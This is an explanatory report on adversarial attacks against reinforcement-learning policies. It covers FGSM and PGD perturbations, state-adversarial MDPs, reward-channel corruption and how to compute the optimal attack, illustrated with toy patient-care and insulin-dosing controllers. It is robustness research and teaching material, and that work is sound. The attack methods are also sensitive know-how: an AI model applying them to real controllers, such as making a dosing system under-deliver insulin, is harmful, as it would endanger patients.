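# Adversarial Attacks on the Cumulative Reward of Sequential Decision Policies

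## What is a sequential decision policy, and what does its reward add up?

A sequential decision policy is a rule that turns observations into actions, one after another, in a setting where each action affects what happens next. Programs that play video games, steer robots or adjust a drug dose through the day use such rules, and in most current research the rule is a neural network. Reinforcement learning is the usual way to produce one. A program tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each, and adjusts the rule to increase the total. An adversarial attack on a policy is a deliberate change, usually a small one, to the data that goes into it. The attacker sometimes wants to cause a single bad action, but often targets the total reward.

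### One patient, four decisions

Suppose a controller looks after a patient who is either well or ill. Once an hour, it reads a monitor and either treats the patient or waits. Treatment makes an ill patient well by the next hour, and without it the patient stays ill. A well patient stays well. The shift lasts four hours, and the patient starts it ill. Real diseases are less predictable, but these rules keep the arithmetic short.

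The **state** $s_t$ is the actual situation at step $t$, here the patient's condition. The **observation** $o_t$ is what the policy receives about it, here the monitor's reading. *Part 1* of OpenAI's introductory course defines a state as a complete description of the world and an observation as a partial one. A loose sensor can make the two differ. A partially observable Markov decision process models this with a function $p(o \mid s)$, which gives the probability of each observation in each state (*Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). In the simpler Markov decision process, the observation reveals the state exactly. OpenAI warns that the usual notation puts $s$ where $o$ would be correct. This is harmless unless someone tampers with $o$ without changing $s$.

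The **action** $a_t$ is what the controller does, either treat or wait. A **transition** is the step from one state to the next, with probability $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. This probability depends only on the current state and action. In the example, every transition probability is 0 or 1, but a more realistic treatment might work seven times in ten.

The **reward** $r_t = R(s_t, a_t)$ is the numerical score for one step. In this example, it is 1 for each hour the patient is well, minus 0.2 each time the controller treats, to represent side effects. An **episode** is one complete run of decisions, here the four-hour shift.

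The **return** is the total reward still to come. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as

$$G_t = \sum_{i=t}^{T-1} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, r_i,$$

where $T$ is the number of steps in the episode and $\gamma$, the **discount factor**, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. The present reward counts in full, the next one is multiplied by $\gamma$, the one after that by $\gamma^2$, and so on to the end of the episode. If the controller treats at once, the four rewards are −0.2, 1, 1 and 1. With $\gamma = 1$ the return from the start is 2.8; with $\gamma = 0.9$ it is about 2.24. With $\gamma = 0$ only the present hour counts, and since treating scores −0.2 now while waiting scores 0, the best controller by that measure never treats anybody.

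Discount factors close to 1 are more common, and they reduce later rewards slowly. In Murphy's example, with a factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. In practice, researchers often train with a discount and then report the undiscounted sum.

The **policy** $\pi(a \mid o)$ gives the probability of each action for each observation. The controller's policy is to treat when the reading is "ill" and wait when it is "well". Some policies use the whole history of observations, but the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) uses only the latest one to simplify the notation. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

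Three more quantities describe how good a situation is:

- **Value**, $V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t = s]$, is the return to expect from state $s$ if the policy carries on as usual.
- **Action-value**, $Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t = s, a_t = a]$, is the return to expect after taking action $a$ now and following the policy from then on.
- **Advantage**, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, is how much better or worse that action is than the policy's usual choice.

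With no discounting and an accurate monitor, the value for the ill patient at the start of the shift is 2.8. If the controller waits one hour before treating, the rewards are 0, −0.2, 1 and 1, so the action-value of waiting is 1.8 and its advantage is −1. The advantage of treating is 0, because the policy already chooses to treat. Waiting earns more than treating in the first hour but less over the rest of the shift.

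### From an observation to an action

A deep Q-network, or DQN, is a neural network that estimates $Q$ for each action. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the method on seven Atari games, with the screen's pixels as input. The program shrinks and crops the last four frames to grey images of 84 by 84 pixels and stacks them. The network passes the stack through two layers that detect local patterns and a third layer of 256 units, then outputs an estimate of $Q$ for each legal action. The program takes the action with the highest estimate, though during training it also makes some random moves to explore. Training moves the estimate for the action just taken towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$, the reward received plus the discounted best estimate at the next step. A DQN for the patient would turn the reading into two estimates,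 ideally 2.8 for treating and 1.8 for waiting. The controller would then treat, unless something made the estimate for waiting the higher of the two.

A policy-gradient method adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known one, proximal policy optimization (PPO). The network outputs a probability for each action, say 0.95 for treating and 0.05 for waiting, and the program draws the action at random with those odds. Where the action is a quantity, such as a dose, the network outputs the centre of a bell curve and the program draws from that curve. After a batch of experience, training estimates the advantage of each action taken and raises the probability of those that did better than usual. PPO limits each update by "clipping": once an action has become about 20 percent more or less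 likely than before, pushing it further in the favoured direction no longer improves the training objective. In the paper's tests on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1, the method scored 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) still treats PPO as the method to improve on.

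### Adversarial examples

An ordinary classifier takes one input and returns one label, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make the classifier get it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* why a slight change can be enough. If a model computes a weighted sum $w^\top x$ of the $n$ numbers in its input $x$, and an attacker adds a change $\eta$ to $x$, the sum changes by $w^\top \eta$. If the attacker shifts every number by a tiny $\varepsilon$, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, all the shifts move the sum in the same direction, by a total of $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight.

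With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 0.1$, changing ten inputs moves the sum by only 0.001. The Atari network has 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 inputs, and changing that many would move a weighted sum by 2.8. Random noise of the same size moves the sum far less, because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave enough like weighted sums for the same attack to work on them.

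The $\varepsilon$ here is the **perturbation budget**, the largest change the attacker may make. (PPO papers use the same letter for the clipping range and DQN papers use it for the rate of random moves, neither of which is related to attacks.) The most common measure of a change's size is the L-infinity norm, $\|\eta\|_\infty = \max_i |\eta_i|$, which is the largest change to any single input. If an attacker moves a monitor's three readings by 0.02, −0.02 and 0.01, the L-infinity norm is 0.02. Under this norm, the attacker can change every reading by up to $\varepsilon$. The L1 norm instead adds up the sizes of all the changes, so an attacker can use the whole budget on a few large ones.

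The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, applies the weighted-sum trick to a real network:

$$\eta = \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

$J$ is the loss, which measures how wrong the network's output is for input $x$ when the right label is $y$, and $\theta$ is the network's parameters. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives the direction to move each value in $x$ to increase the loss. The attacker moves every value once, by the full $\varepsilon$, in that direction. On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, Goodfellow and colleagues used a large $\varepsilon$ of 0.25 and got one network to misclassify 89.4 percent of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent.

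Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps where FGSM takes one big one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the step as

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^k + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^k, y))\big).$$

The attacker computes the gradient at the current altered input and moves the input by a small amount $\alpha$. If the result is outside the allowed set $\mathcal{S}$ around the original, the projection $\Pi$ moves it back to the edge. The attacker repeats these steps, often from several random starting points. For five images from each of two standard datasets, Mądry and colleagues ran the search from 100,000 starting points and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better. They allow that isolated worse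 inputs may exist, so a network that survives PGD has passed a hard test but has not been proven robust. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

Both methods are **white-box** attacks because they need the gradient, and computing it exactly requires the network's parameters. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines white-box attacks as those made with full knowledge of the system. It acknowledges that this is a very strong assumption, made to test the system against the worst case. In a **black-box** attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. NIST calls everything in between grey-box. Denying attackers access to the model protects it less than one might hope, because adversarial examples transfer between models. An attacker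 can train a substitute model, compute the change on that, and use it against the real target.

### From one answer to a total

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, applied these attacks to trained policies. An earlier technical report had studied sabotage during training; theirs was the first work on adversarial examples at test time. They trained policies on four Atari games with DQN and two policy-gradient methods, then used FGSM to perturb the incoming frames.

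A game frame has no correct label, so Huang and colleagues assumed that the policy plays well and used its preferred action as the label. The attack then pushes the network away from that action. A DQN selects the action with the highest output, so a tiny change to the input usually leaves its choice unchanged, and the gradient is zero. To compute the attack, they converted these outputs into probabilities without changing the policy itself. They also tried black-box attacks, in which the attacker trains a separate policy, computes the input changes on it and applies them to the target, with or without knowing which algorithm trained the target.

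They measured success by the game score, averaged over ten runs. In many cases, a budget of 0.001 per pixel, too small to show up in an ordinary 8-bit image, cut the score by half or more. So the attack targeted one action at a time, while they measured its effect on the return. Many later studies make only one of these two choices, or confuse the two.

A classifier's answer on one scan has no effect on which scan comes next, but the controller gets the same patient back an hour later, in whatever state its last decision left them. The two are easy to confuse because the network inside a policy can look just like a classifier, and OpenAI says that a policy over a fixed list of actions is built the same way as a classifier. Treatment choices can also have no effect on the next case. In Murphy's example of a clinical trial, the doctor picks a treatment for each new patient, and what happens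 to one patient does not alter the condition of the next. Liu, in *RL Basics*, a set of Stanford course notes, adds that the learner often never finds out what the correct action was, only whether things went well.

Here is the four-hour shift again, with at most one false reading.

| Readings | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 | Wrong actions | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All true | −0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.8 |
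| False "well" in hour 1 | 0 | −0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.8 |
| False "ill" in hour 4 | −0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 2.6 |

The controller chooses three of four actions correctly under either attack, so the two attacks are equally harmful when it is scored as a classifier. When it is scored as a policy, the early attack reduces the total reward by 1.0 and the late one by 0.2. Researchers judge a **single-output attack** by whether a prediction or an action changed, and that test does not distinguish the two.

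Changing more of a policy's choices does not always do more damage. In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021) construct a small grid in which the routes to the best and worst outcomes pass through the same square and both go right from it. An attack that disrupts the policy's choice at every square also disrupts this move, which makes the worst outcome less likely, so the most harmful attack leaves the move unchanged.

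## How does a changed input alter the reward of a whole episode?

An attack on the observation can lower the true return only if it changes at least one action. For example, a monitor can show the wrong number all night without affecting the patient's condition if the treatment stays the same. When an action does change, it leads to a different state, and the later rewards depend on that state. This report calls this effect the **action route**.

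A false reading can also change the recorded reward (the **reward route**). If a program scores the patient's condition from the same monitor, it may record the wrong score even when the treatment is right. The consequences depend on who uses that score.

### The action route

At each step of an attacked episode, the environment is in a true state $s_t$, but the attacker shows the policy a false state $\nu(s_t)$. The policy draws its action from $\pi(a \mid \nu(s_t))$, and the environment produces the reward and the next state from that action and the true $s_t$. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) formalised this as the state-adversarial Markov decision process, or SA-MDP, in which an adversary may replace each observation with any other from a permitted set, usually of nearby ones. *Robust off-policy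 Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary* (2024) uses the same set-up and stresses that the perturbation deceives only the policy. *Online Robust Policy Learning in the Presence of Unknown Adversaries* (2018) includes this separation in its definition of an attack, under which the adversary may alter the observation channel but not the reward channel, and must lower the return.

The reward function $R(s,a)$ stays the same throughout, but the rewards fall because the policy takes worse actions and reaches worse states. The attacker doesn't have to keep interfering. One wrong action can leave the patient in worse condition than the policy otherwise would have, which can lower later rewards even if the next reading is accurate.

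Ordinary sensor faults can affect an episode in the same way. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) describes "compression lows", in which a continuous glucose monitor gives falsely low readings because something is pressing on it, often while the wearer sleeps. Dosing controllers frequently treat the drop as real and cut the insulin, so the patient gets too little. The researchers retrained a controller to favour higher doses when readings fell sharply. It gave significantly more insulin during these drops, but its reward hardly changed, possibly because the original controller was already compensating for the false lows.

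A changed input can lower the reward only by changing the policy's actions, so a policy whose actions don't depend on its inputs is immune. In a three-state example from Zhang and colleagues, the policy that is best without an attack earns nothing under attack, because the adversary can make it choose the wrong action in every state. A policy that acts at random earns less without an attack, but the same attack doesn't reduce its reward.

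### The reward route

Designers of insulin controllers often compute the reward from the same glucose readings that the policy observes. *A Type-1 Diabetes simulator implemented in Python for Reinforcement Learning purpose* (Xie, 2018) provides 30 virtual patients, a controller that observes a glucose sensor, and a reward based on the last hour's glucose measurements. One sample reward function gives −1 if the latest measurement is above 180, −2 if it is below 70, and 1 otherwise. Suppose a patient's true level is 250 and a false reading puts it at 120. The false reading gives the controller no reason to deliver more insulin, so it can affect the reward through the controller's action. If the reward function uses the same reading, it also returns 1 instead of −1.

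Xie's default reward is the previous risk score minus the current one, so over an episode everything cancels except the first and last scores. One false reading in the middle makes one reward too low and a neighbouring one too high by the same amount, so the errors cancel in the undiscounted total. For the same reason, a dangerous afternoon would not lower the total if the patient had recovered by the end of the day. The reward algorithm in *Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Daily Injection (MDI) Therapy in Type 1 Diabetes* takes a similar approach to inputs, using current sensor readings and the previous three hours of readings, meals and doses.

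Sometimes a second model reads the input and produces the reward. A medical questionnaire, for instance, can use a diagnostic model's confidence as its reward. Chatbot developers use reward models, which are networks that score the quality of a response. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes a method that searches for responses a reward model rates highly and other judges do not. In the paper's main test, the method succeeded against all three leading reward models, the largest of which has 340 billion parameters. The experiment shows that a learned reward can be badly wrong, but it measured scores for single responses, not the return of an episode.

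*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes the true reward $\dot r$ from the observed reward $\hat r = C_s(\dot r)$, where the function $C_s$ describes the corruption in state $s$. In one example, water from a shower shorts out a household robot's reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading for as long as the robot stays there. The paper evaluates every policy by the true reward it collects, regardless of the observed reward.

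A wrong recorded reward affects the patient only if it is used. After training, a policy of the form $\pi(a \mid o)$ doesn't use rewards. Some policies do take past rewards as inputs, as in Everitt and colleagues' work. A false reward then acts as a false observation and can affect the patient through the policy's actions. If the policy is still learning, the recorded reward affects what it learns. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes in its review of earlier attacks that an altered reward signal can steer Q-learning to a policy that serves the attacker.

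A changed input can also distort the measured reward when the reward is calculated from that input. In *Personalized Type 1 Diabetes Management*, Taku, Gupta and Singhal (2026) trained a DQN to recommend insulin doses, using data from twelve people. Glucose levels are part of the policy's state and also determine its reward. The evaluation reports a reward score of 10 and a time in range of 64.06 percent, which is the share of glucose readings within the target range. The study does not examine attacks, but a fault that moved the readings into the target range would improve both figures regardless of the patients' actual glucose levels.

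More analysis of the same record can't solve this, as Everitt and colleagues prove for learning agents. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and a log shows a reward of 1 for each of ten hours. The sensor may be accurate, in which case the true total is 10, or it may be inverting a true reward of 0 every hour, in which case the true total is 0. Both cases produce the same log, so neither a policy that learns from it nor a person evaluating that policy can tell which is true. The theorem assumes that any corruption is possible. The problem is easier if some states are known to have accurate rewards, and for a glucose controller an occasional laboratory blood test might serve that purpose.

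An operator could also monitor the reward during use and raise an alarm when it drops. This alarm can miss an attack if the reward is false, and sometimes even if it is accurate. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) considers policies that must keep a separate total, the cost of safety violations, below a limit. Its "maximum reward" attacker alters the observations to increase the reward. If the policy already has the highest reward possible within the limit, an attack that increases the reward must also push the cost over the limit, and an operator monitoring only the reward would think the policy had improved.

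### Four places to interfere

Observations and rewards are two of the things an attacker can alter. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) divides each step into four exchanges of information and defines an attack surface for each. The table adds an example of each surface from insulin dosing.

| Surface | What the attacker changes | What it affects directly | Example |
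|---|---|---|---|
| State | The true state | Observation, reward and next state | Secretly giving the patient sugar |
| Observation | What the policy receives | Action | Falsifying the sensor reading |
| Action | The action after the policy chooses it | Reward and next state | Overriding the pump |
| Reward | The reward that the policy's owner receives | The record | Editing the score log |

The action route is an observation attack. The reward route combines an observation attack with a reward attack, and an attacker can carry out both with a single false reading. McMahan and colleagues define the victim's value as the reward it *receives*, so an edited log counts as a loss even if nothing else happened. The true reward is the better measure for a patient.

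One experiment compared three of the attack surfaces on a 10 × 10 grid. The victim had 20 moves to get from one corner to the opposite one. It earned 1 for reaching the goal and 1 for each further move it stayed there, and it lost 20 each time it entered a lava cell. The shortest route takes 18 moves, so the best possible return is 3. The attacker could interfere only in two unmonitored corners of the grid, and in each test it used the most damaging attack available on the surface being tested.

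Observation attacks cut the return from 3 to −100, the equivalent of five lava penalties, by making the victim walk into the lava. Action attacks cut it to −160. One would expect action attacks to do at least as much damage here, because the attacker can order any move, whereas a false observation can only produce moves that the policy would make in response to some observation. State attacks only cut the return to 0, although they look the most powerful. The attacker could put the victim directly in the lava, but the victim then observed its true position and walked straight out. Under an observation attack, the policy keeps acting on false information for as long as the attack lasts.

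### Four steps with a fragile patient

The grid gives the total damage but doesn't say how much each wrong action contributed. A smaller example makes that easy to work out. It has a new patient, who is more fragile than the one in the four-hour shift and is either stable or unstable. The controller either holds or treats:

- Holding keeps a stable patient stable, and treating a stable patient makes them unstable.
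- Treating an unstable patient restores them with probability 0.5, and holding leaves them unstable.

The episode has four steps, with no discounting. Each step that ends with the patient stable earns 1, and treatment carries no penalty. The patient starts stable. The policy holds when the reading is "stable" and treats when it is "unstable", so with accurate readings it holds four times and the return is 4.

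Suppose the monitor falsely reads "unstable" at step 1 and is accurate after that. The policy treats a stable patient, who becomes unstable, and the step earns 0. From step 2 on, the policy correctly treats the patient, but each treatment works only half the time. The patient recovers at step 2 with probability 1/2, for a return of 3, at step 3 with probability 1/4, for a return of 2, and at step 4 with probability 1/8, for a return of 1. In the remaining 1/8 of cases, the patient never recovers and the return is 0. The average return is 2.125.

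The same calculation works for a single false reading at any step.

| Step with the wrong action | Earned before it | Earned at that step | Expected afterwards | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.125 | 2.125 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Each attack changes one of the four actions and reduces the reward by exactly 1 at the step where it happens. The rest of the loss comes from later steps, where the policy makes no mistakes. This later loss is 0.875 for the earliest attack and zero for the last.

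### Adding up the cost of wrong actions

With several wrong actions, the losses interact, and the tool for separating them is the performance-difference identity. Let $\pi$ be the original policy and $\tilde\pi$ the same policy under attack. The return lost is

$$V^{\pi}(s_0) - V^{\tilde\pi}(s_0) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t} A^{\pi}(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

To calculate the average discounted reward lost to an attack, we run many episodes under attack and record the original policy's advantage for the action taken at each step. We then discount these advantages, add them up for each episode, average the sums and reverse the sign.

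In *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, Kakade and Langford (2002) proved the identity as a lemma about improving policies. Their version has an extra factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ because it replaces the discounted sum over steps with an average over the states visited, in which earlier visits count for more. In *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) used the identity as the starting point for a training method. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) proves a version for episodes of fixed length, and Sun (2021) derives the discounted version line by line in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma*.

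It applies to attacks because an attacked policy is itself a policy. Zhang and colleagues point out that a fixed policy $\pi$ and a fixed adversary $\nu$ together form a single policy that takes action $a$ in true state $s$ with probability $\pi(a \mid \nu(s))$. If the attack changes from step to step, the state can include the step number. Qiaoben and colleagues also treat the attacked policy as a policy when they bound the damage an attack does.

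The proof, which *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) gives in a few lines, uses a sum whose terms cancel. On average, the advantage of an action is the reward it brings, plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current state:

$$A^{\pi}(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[r_t + \gamma V^{\pi}(s_{t+1}) - V^{\pi}(s_t)\big].$$

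We multiply the term for each step by $\gamma^t$ and add up the terms. The value of each state between the first and the last appears with a plus sign at one step and a minus sign at the next, so these values cancel. The value at the end of the episode is 0, so the sum is the total reward under attack minus $V^\pi(s_0)$, the expected return of the original policy without the attack.

If the attacker reports the opposite of the truth in all four readings of the fragile patient, no step ends with the patient stable. Every reward is therefore 0, and the advantage equals the change in value.

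| Step | True state | Reading | Action | Value before | Value after | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stable | "Unstable" | Treat | 4 | 2.125 | −1.875 |
| 2 | Unstable | "Stable" | Hold | 2.125 | 1.25 | −0.875 |
| 3 | Unstable | "Stable" | Hold | 1.25 | 0.5 | −0.75 |
| 4 | Unstable | "Stable" | Hold | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The advantages sum to −4, and the return falls from 4 to 0. The values in the table are those of the original policy with accurate readings, so the −1.875 at step 1 is calculated assuming correct treatment afterward. Each later wrong action lowers the expected return further by reducing the patient's chance of recovery. At step 4, a wrong action would lower it by 1 if the patient were still stable, but here it lowers it by only 0.5 because the patient was already unstable and had only an even chance of recovering.

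### A recording of normal operation gives the wrong answer

The average in the identity is over the states that occur *under attack*. A recording of normal operation would be much more convenient to use, because one could alter each recorded observation, see which actions change, and add up their advantages. But for the fragile patient, such a recording contains only stable states, so it omits any unstable states that occur under attack.

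If the attacker always reports the opposite of the truth, all four recorded actions change, with advantages of −1.875, −1.75, −1.5 and −1. These add up to an estimated loss of 6.125, but the actual loss cannot exceed 4, because the original return was 4 and no reward is negative.

A different attacker reports "unstable" at step 1 and "stable" at every later step. On the recording, the later reports are true, so only the first action changes, and the estimated loss is 1.875. But in a live episode, the patient is unstable after step 1, and the false reports of "stable" stop the policy from treating. The live episode is identical to the one in the table above, and the loss is 4. The two attacks have the same effect in a live episode, but on the recording one changes four actions and the other changes one, and neither estimate of the loss is correct.

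Schulman and colleagues use this kind of estimate because the exact expression is hard to optimise. Their training method replaces the states that the new policy would visit with those that the old policy visited. The substitution is accurate when the policy changes only slightly, so they limit the size of each update. An attacker has no reason to keep the change small. Kakade and Langford called the underlying problem a "measure mismatch", meaning that advantages can be small on average over the states that one policy visits and large over those that another visits.

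### Changed actions that cost nothing

If two actions are equally good, swapping one for the other does not change the expected return. Suppose the fragile patient's controller could hold in two ways, by leaving the patient alone or by giving a harmless placebo, and the policy always chose the first. An attack that switched it to the placebo at every step would change all four actions but leave the return at 4, because every advantage in the identity would be 0.

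*Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) shows two moments from one game of the video game Pong. A small perturbation when the ball is about to reach the paddle switches the policy's move from up to down, and the paddle misses the ball, but a perturbation when the ball is far away has no effect on the reward. Lin and colleagues therefore measure an attack's success by how much it reduces the reward.

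A changed action can even increase the return, because the replacement may have a positive advantage if the policy's preferred action was a poor choice. *Gimitest* (2026), a paper on a tool for testing policies, notes that FGSM attacks on policies are based on the assumption that the policy is optimal.

While a large change in the actions can cost nothing, a small enough change can never cost much. Zhang and colleagues prove that under the strongest attack, the loss from any starting state is at most

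$$2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max}\, D,$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the size of the largest possible reward. $D$ is the greatest shift in action probabilities that a permitted false observation can cause in any state, on a scale from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete switch. The guarantee is weak in practice. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the factor in front of $D$ is 19,802, but no policy can earn more than 100 in the first place. The bound therefore rules out a total loss only if $D$ is below about 0.005. A DQN always takes its top-rated action, so for a DQN $D$ is either 0 or 1. If an attacker can change its action in even one state, the bound gives no useful limit on the loss.

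## What is the most reward an attacker can take from a fixed policy?

If a policy has finished training and its environment has a manageable number of states, a short calculation gives the exact return the policy earns under the strongest observation attack. A bound is only necessary when this return is too hard to compute exactly.

### Computing the worst case

Zhang and colleagues define an SA-MDP as $(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, B, R, p, \gamma)$, which adds $B$ to the states, actions, rewards, transition probabilities and discount factor of an ordinary Markov decision process. $B(s)$ is the set of observations that the adversary may show the policy when the true state is $s$. For a glucose monitor, $B(s)$ might contain every reading within 5 units of the true level. The adversary $\nu$ picks one observation from $B(s)$ for each true state $s$ and shows it every time that state occurs.

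A partially observable Markov decision process also separates observations from states, but its probabilities $p(o \mid s)$ are fixed in advance. It can model a faulty sensor, whose error probabilities in each state don't depend on the policy using it. An adversary instead picks the errors that most reduce the reward of one particular policy.

The worst-case value $\tilde V$ of a fixed policy $\pi$ satisfies

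$$\tilde V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde V(s')\big].$$

For each permitted false observation $\hat s$, we find the actions the policy would take and add their immediate reward to the value of the next states under continued attack. The lowest total is the worst case.

Since $\tilde V$ is on both sides, we have to solve for it. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm starts with a guess, such as 0 for every state, and repeatedly puts it into the right-hand side to get the next guess. This always converges to the correct values because the right-hand side is a **contraction**, meaning that it brings any two guesses closer together. Suppose two guesses differ by at most $d$ in every state. For a given false observation, the actions, rewards and next states are the same under both guesses, so the two totals differ by at most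 $\gamma d$. Since this is true for every false observation, the lowest totals under the two guesses also differ by at most $\gamma d$. One of the guesses could be the correct answer, so each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$.

Take the fragile patient again, but let the care continue indefinitely with a discount factor of 0.9. Suppose the attacker can make a stable patient look unstable but cannot do the reverse. The equations are then

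$$\tilde V(\text{stable}) = \min\{1 + 0.9\,\tilde V(\text{stable}),\ 0.9\,\tilde V(\text{unstable})\},$$

$$\tilde V(\text{unstable}) = 0.5\,[1 + 0.9\,\tilde V(\text{stable})] + 0.5\,[0.9\,\tilde V(\text{unstable})].$$

| Round | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Initial guess | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 1.03 |
| Limit | 3.10 | 3.45 |
| Value with no attack | 10 | 9.09 |

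After 50 rounds, both values are accurate to within 0.02. The attack removes 69 percent of the value of a stable patient. An unstable patient then has a slightly higher value than a stable one, because the attacker cannot interfere with the unstable patient's treatment.

The algorithm has to check every permitted false observation in every state. This is easy with two states but impossible for an Atari game, where shifting each of the 28,224 inputs up or down by one level already gives $2^{28{,}224}$ possible observations. Attackers of large networks therefore have to approximate the minimum.

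### An example where the best policy earns nothing

In Zhang and colleagues' three-state example, the policy can either stay where it is or move on, from state 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, and from 3 back to 1. It earns 1 for moving out of state 1, 1 for each step it stays in state 2 or 3, and nothing otherwise. The discount factor is 0.99, so the highest possible return is 100. The attacker may show any state in place of any other. (The paper's printed transition table does not quite match these rules, but the values it reports do.)

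| Policy | Value from states 1, 2, 3 with no attack | Value from states 1, 2, 3 under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| Move in 1, stay in 2 and 3 | 100, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Always stay | 0, 100, 100 | 0, 100, 100 |
| Always move | 33.67, 33.00, 33.33 | 33.67, 33.00, 33.33 |
| Choose at random, 50:50 | 50, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 50 |

The policy in the top row is the best one without an attack. The attacker shows state 2 when the true state is 1, so the policy stays and earns nothing. When the true state is 2 or 3, the attacker shows state 1, so the policy moves on and again earns nothing.

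Six of the eight deterministic policies stay in some states and move in others. The attacker can make any of these policies take either action at any time, so it can reduce their reward to 0. The other two always take the same action, so false observations have no effect on them, nor on the policy that chooses at random. In an ordinary Markov decision process, some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any random one. Under this attack, no deterministic policy does as well as the random one from all three states, since always staying earns nothing from state 1 and always moving earns only about 33 from each state.

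### The attacker's own decision problem

Zhang and colleagues prove that finding the worst attack on a fixed policy means solving an ordinary Markov decision process. The attacker's actions are the false observations it can show, and its reward is the negative of the policy's reward. The policy is part of the attacker's environment, a fixed rule that turns observations into actions with known probabilities.

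Standard results about decision processes therefore apply to attacks. There is always a deterministic attack that is optimal from every starting state, and it needs no memory if the policy has none. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* likewise proves that, for attackers trying to raise the safety cost or the reward, some deterministic attack always does at least as well as any random one.

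McMahan and colleagues extend this to all four attack surfaces with a **meta-MDP**, in which each time step has four sub-steps, one for each surface. The meta-MDP's state at each sub-step is what has passed between the policy and the environment so far in that time step. After the observation, for instance, the state is the pair $(s, o)$, and the attacker can choose any false observation in the set $\mathcal{B}(s,o)$. The discount factor for each sub-step is $\gamma^{1/4}$, so four sub-steps discount rewards as much as one ordinary step. To study observation attacks alone, one gives the attacker no choice at the other three sub-steps.

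The attacker also has its own reward function $g(s,a,r)$, which can represent almost any goal. Setting $g = -r$ gives the usual attacker, which wants the policy to earn as little as possible. An attacker that wants to control the policy can instead choose a target policy $\pi^\dagger$ and set $g$ to 1 when the victim's action matches $\pi^\dagger(s)$ and 0 otherwise. The optimal attack then makes the victim imitate the target as often as the permitted changes allow. For example, an attacker could make an insulin controller behave like one that always gives low doses, without modifying the controller.

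For finite problems, the attacker can solve the meta-MDP in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. McMahan and colleagues' 10 × 10 grid has 100 cells, 100 possible observations, 5 actions and 3 possible rewards, which gives about 210,000 situations. Including the move number, from 1 to 20, brings this to 4.2 million, which a computer can still handle easily.

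An attacker that doesn't know the policy or the environment can still learn the optimal attack with any standard reinforcement learning method, and the number of trials it needs is also polynomial. Keeping the policy secret therefore slows the attacker down but doesn't make its problem intractable. The attacker must observe the true state, the observation, the action and the reward as they occur, which many outsiders couldn't do.

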